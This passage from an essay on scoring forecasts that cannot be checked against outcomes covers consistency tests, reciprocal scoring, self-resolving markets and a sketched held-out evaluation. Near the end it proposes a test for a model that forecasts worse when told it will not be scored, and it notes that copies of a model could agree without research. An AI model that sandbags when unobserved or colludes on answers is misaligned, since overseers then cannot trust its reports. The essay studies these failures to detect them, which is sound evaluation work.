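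| Test | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Change in violations after OpenForecaster's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.92 | 0.71 | −15% |
| Two conditions in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 | −3% |
| Two events both happening | 0.68 | 0.54 | −75% |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | −33% |
| One event implying another | 0.51 | 0.21 | −67% |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | +46% |
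| All ten tests | 0.62 | 0.49 | −15% |

Training on news from before May 2025 made forecasts about events up to 2028 somewhat more consistent. By a second measure, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from being consistent, the overall improvement was only 4%. The forecasts improved little on the two tests with conditions, which tracked accuracy best. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that the long-run forecasts became more accurate.

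The negation result is a fault, whatever it implies about accuracy. The average violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063, which is what a model would get by giving 50% to a claim and 74% to its opposite. Such a model may give quite different odds of a treaty surviving until 2028, depending on whether someone asks if it will survive or if it will collapse.

Rewarding consistency directly is risky. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small model's forecasts to do better on one consistency test, the forecasts didn't reliably improve on other tests and were no more accurate. A model can also pass several of the tests by answering 50% to everything. The correlations in the table probably arise partly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, so training on the tests could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

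Consistency checks also miss any error that affects all of a model's forecasts consistently. The model that learned from trial reports could pass by giving 12% to heart damage and 88% to no heart damage, even if both figures are wrong. A historian with a coherent but mistaken theory of what caused the war could also pass.

### Paying forecasters to agree

Another approach, proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), is to divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to look carefully for the truth, each person's best prediction of that group's median is their own honest estimate.

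Researchers tested the incentive with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for agreement did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (*p* = 0.03).

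*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this design is closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy than to two groups scoring each other. The experiment therefore mostly supports using a panel with a proven record, and only over a few weeks. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, but they were rewarded for converging, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

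Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same answer to how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. They can settle only on 500 million if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling and that anyone who does it will reach the same number. Copies of one AI model could agree even more easily, without any research.

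Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster as the standard. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability, and the last forecast then stands in for the outcome. If the last forecast is *r*, someone who moved the market from *a* to *b* receives

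*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

The market scores forecasters against the last forecast instead of the outcome. The idea is that the last forecaster has seen so much independent evidence that their forecast is nearly as good as the outcome. Moving the market from 50% to 60% earns about 0.06 if the last forecast is 70%, and loses about 0.06 if it is 40%. The final few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because they could too easily influence the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each forecaster does best by being honest too.

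The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same correct understanding of how evidence relates to the outcome, and that their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. It therefore doesn't cover errors that forecasters share. Suppose the true chance is 30%, but everyone has read the same flawed review and says 70%. One forecaster notices the flaw and moves the market to 30%. If later forecasters ignore this and return to 70%, that forecaster loses 0.34. In a market that paid on real outcomes, they would have gained 0.34 on average. In the self-resolving market, they profit only if they persuade later forecasters.

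Adding forecasters doesn't help with a shared error. If each forecast has an individual error with variance *v* and a shared error with variance *s*, and the two are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

*s* + *v*/*n*.

If forecasters typically share an error of 10 percentage points and each also has an individual error of typically 20 (both figures are invented), a single forecast is off by about 22 points. The average of 100 forecasts is off by about 10, and adding more forecasters would not bring it below 10. In the tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors cancelled. But superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and rewarding them for agreeing with each other would not have fixed that shared error. Language models that learned from much of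 the same text could easily share more errors than people do.

### Holding out long horizons and whole subjects

Trainers can test whether the training carries over to claims unlike those it used, although no experiment can measure accuracy on claims that never resolve. The design below is an untested sketch of such a test, and its numbers are invented.

1. The trainer sorts resolved claims by subject and horizon, then trains a model only on claims that resolved within three months. The training set leaves out all longer claims and one entire subject, such as medicine.
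2. The trainer scores the model on the claims left out and compares it with three others: the untrained model, the untrained model with a simple correction for overconfidence, and a copy that also trained on other long-horizon and medical claims.
3. A judge trained on the same short claims marks every long-horizon forecast when the model makes it. The trainer seals these marks and compares them with the Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

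Suppose that on the long-horizon claims, the untrained model has a Brier score of 0.24, the model trained on short claims scores 0.21, and the copy that also trained on long claims scores 0.18. Training on short claims alone then gives half the improvement that training on both gives. If the simple correction for overconfidence also reaches 0.21, probably only calibration carried over. If the difference between two models' scores on a single claim has a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an average difference of 0.03 with 80% power takes about 350 independent claims.

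To test the judge's marks, the trainer needs to compare forecasts of the same claim. Otherwise the judge could do well just by giving high marks to forecasts about easy claims. The trainer can count how often the forecast with the higher mark gets the better Brier score. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. Even a perfect judge would often give the higher mark to the forecast that scores worse, because a single outcome can favour the worse forecast.

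Two more tests could reveal problems that scores on ordinary claims can't detect. The first tests whether the model has learned to predict what is true or what gets recorded. The trainer trains it on first reports, such as the first published estimates of economic growth, and scores it on later corrections, such as the figures revised years later. The second tests honesty. The trainer tells the model that nobody will ever check a random half of the claims, and then checks them all. If the forecasts in that half are worse, the model's honesty or effort depends on expecting to be scored. A capable model might not believe that those claims will go unchecked, so finding no difference would be less informative than finding one.

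The clearest evidence against carry-over would be if the trained model's lead over the untrained model shrank as the horizon grew, say from 0.04 at one month to 0.02 at six months and nothing at two years. There would then be no reason to expect a lead on claims that never resolve. It would also count against carry-over if the judge's choices fell to 50% on the subject it had never seen, or if training made the model worse at predicting corrected figures. Good results on these tests would be weaker evidence for carry-over than bad results would be against it, because a claim about what would have happened in 1914 differs from a five-year forecast in more than its horizon.

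The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will allow a similar test of people in 2030, when its next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The Institute plans to examine whether people who forecast well over three years also do well over eight, and whether the best of them hold different views about the rest of the century.
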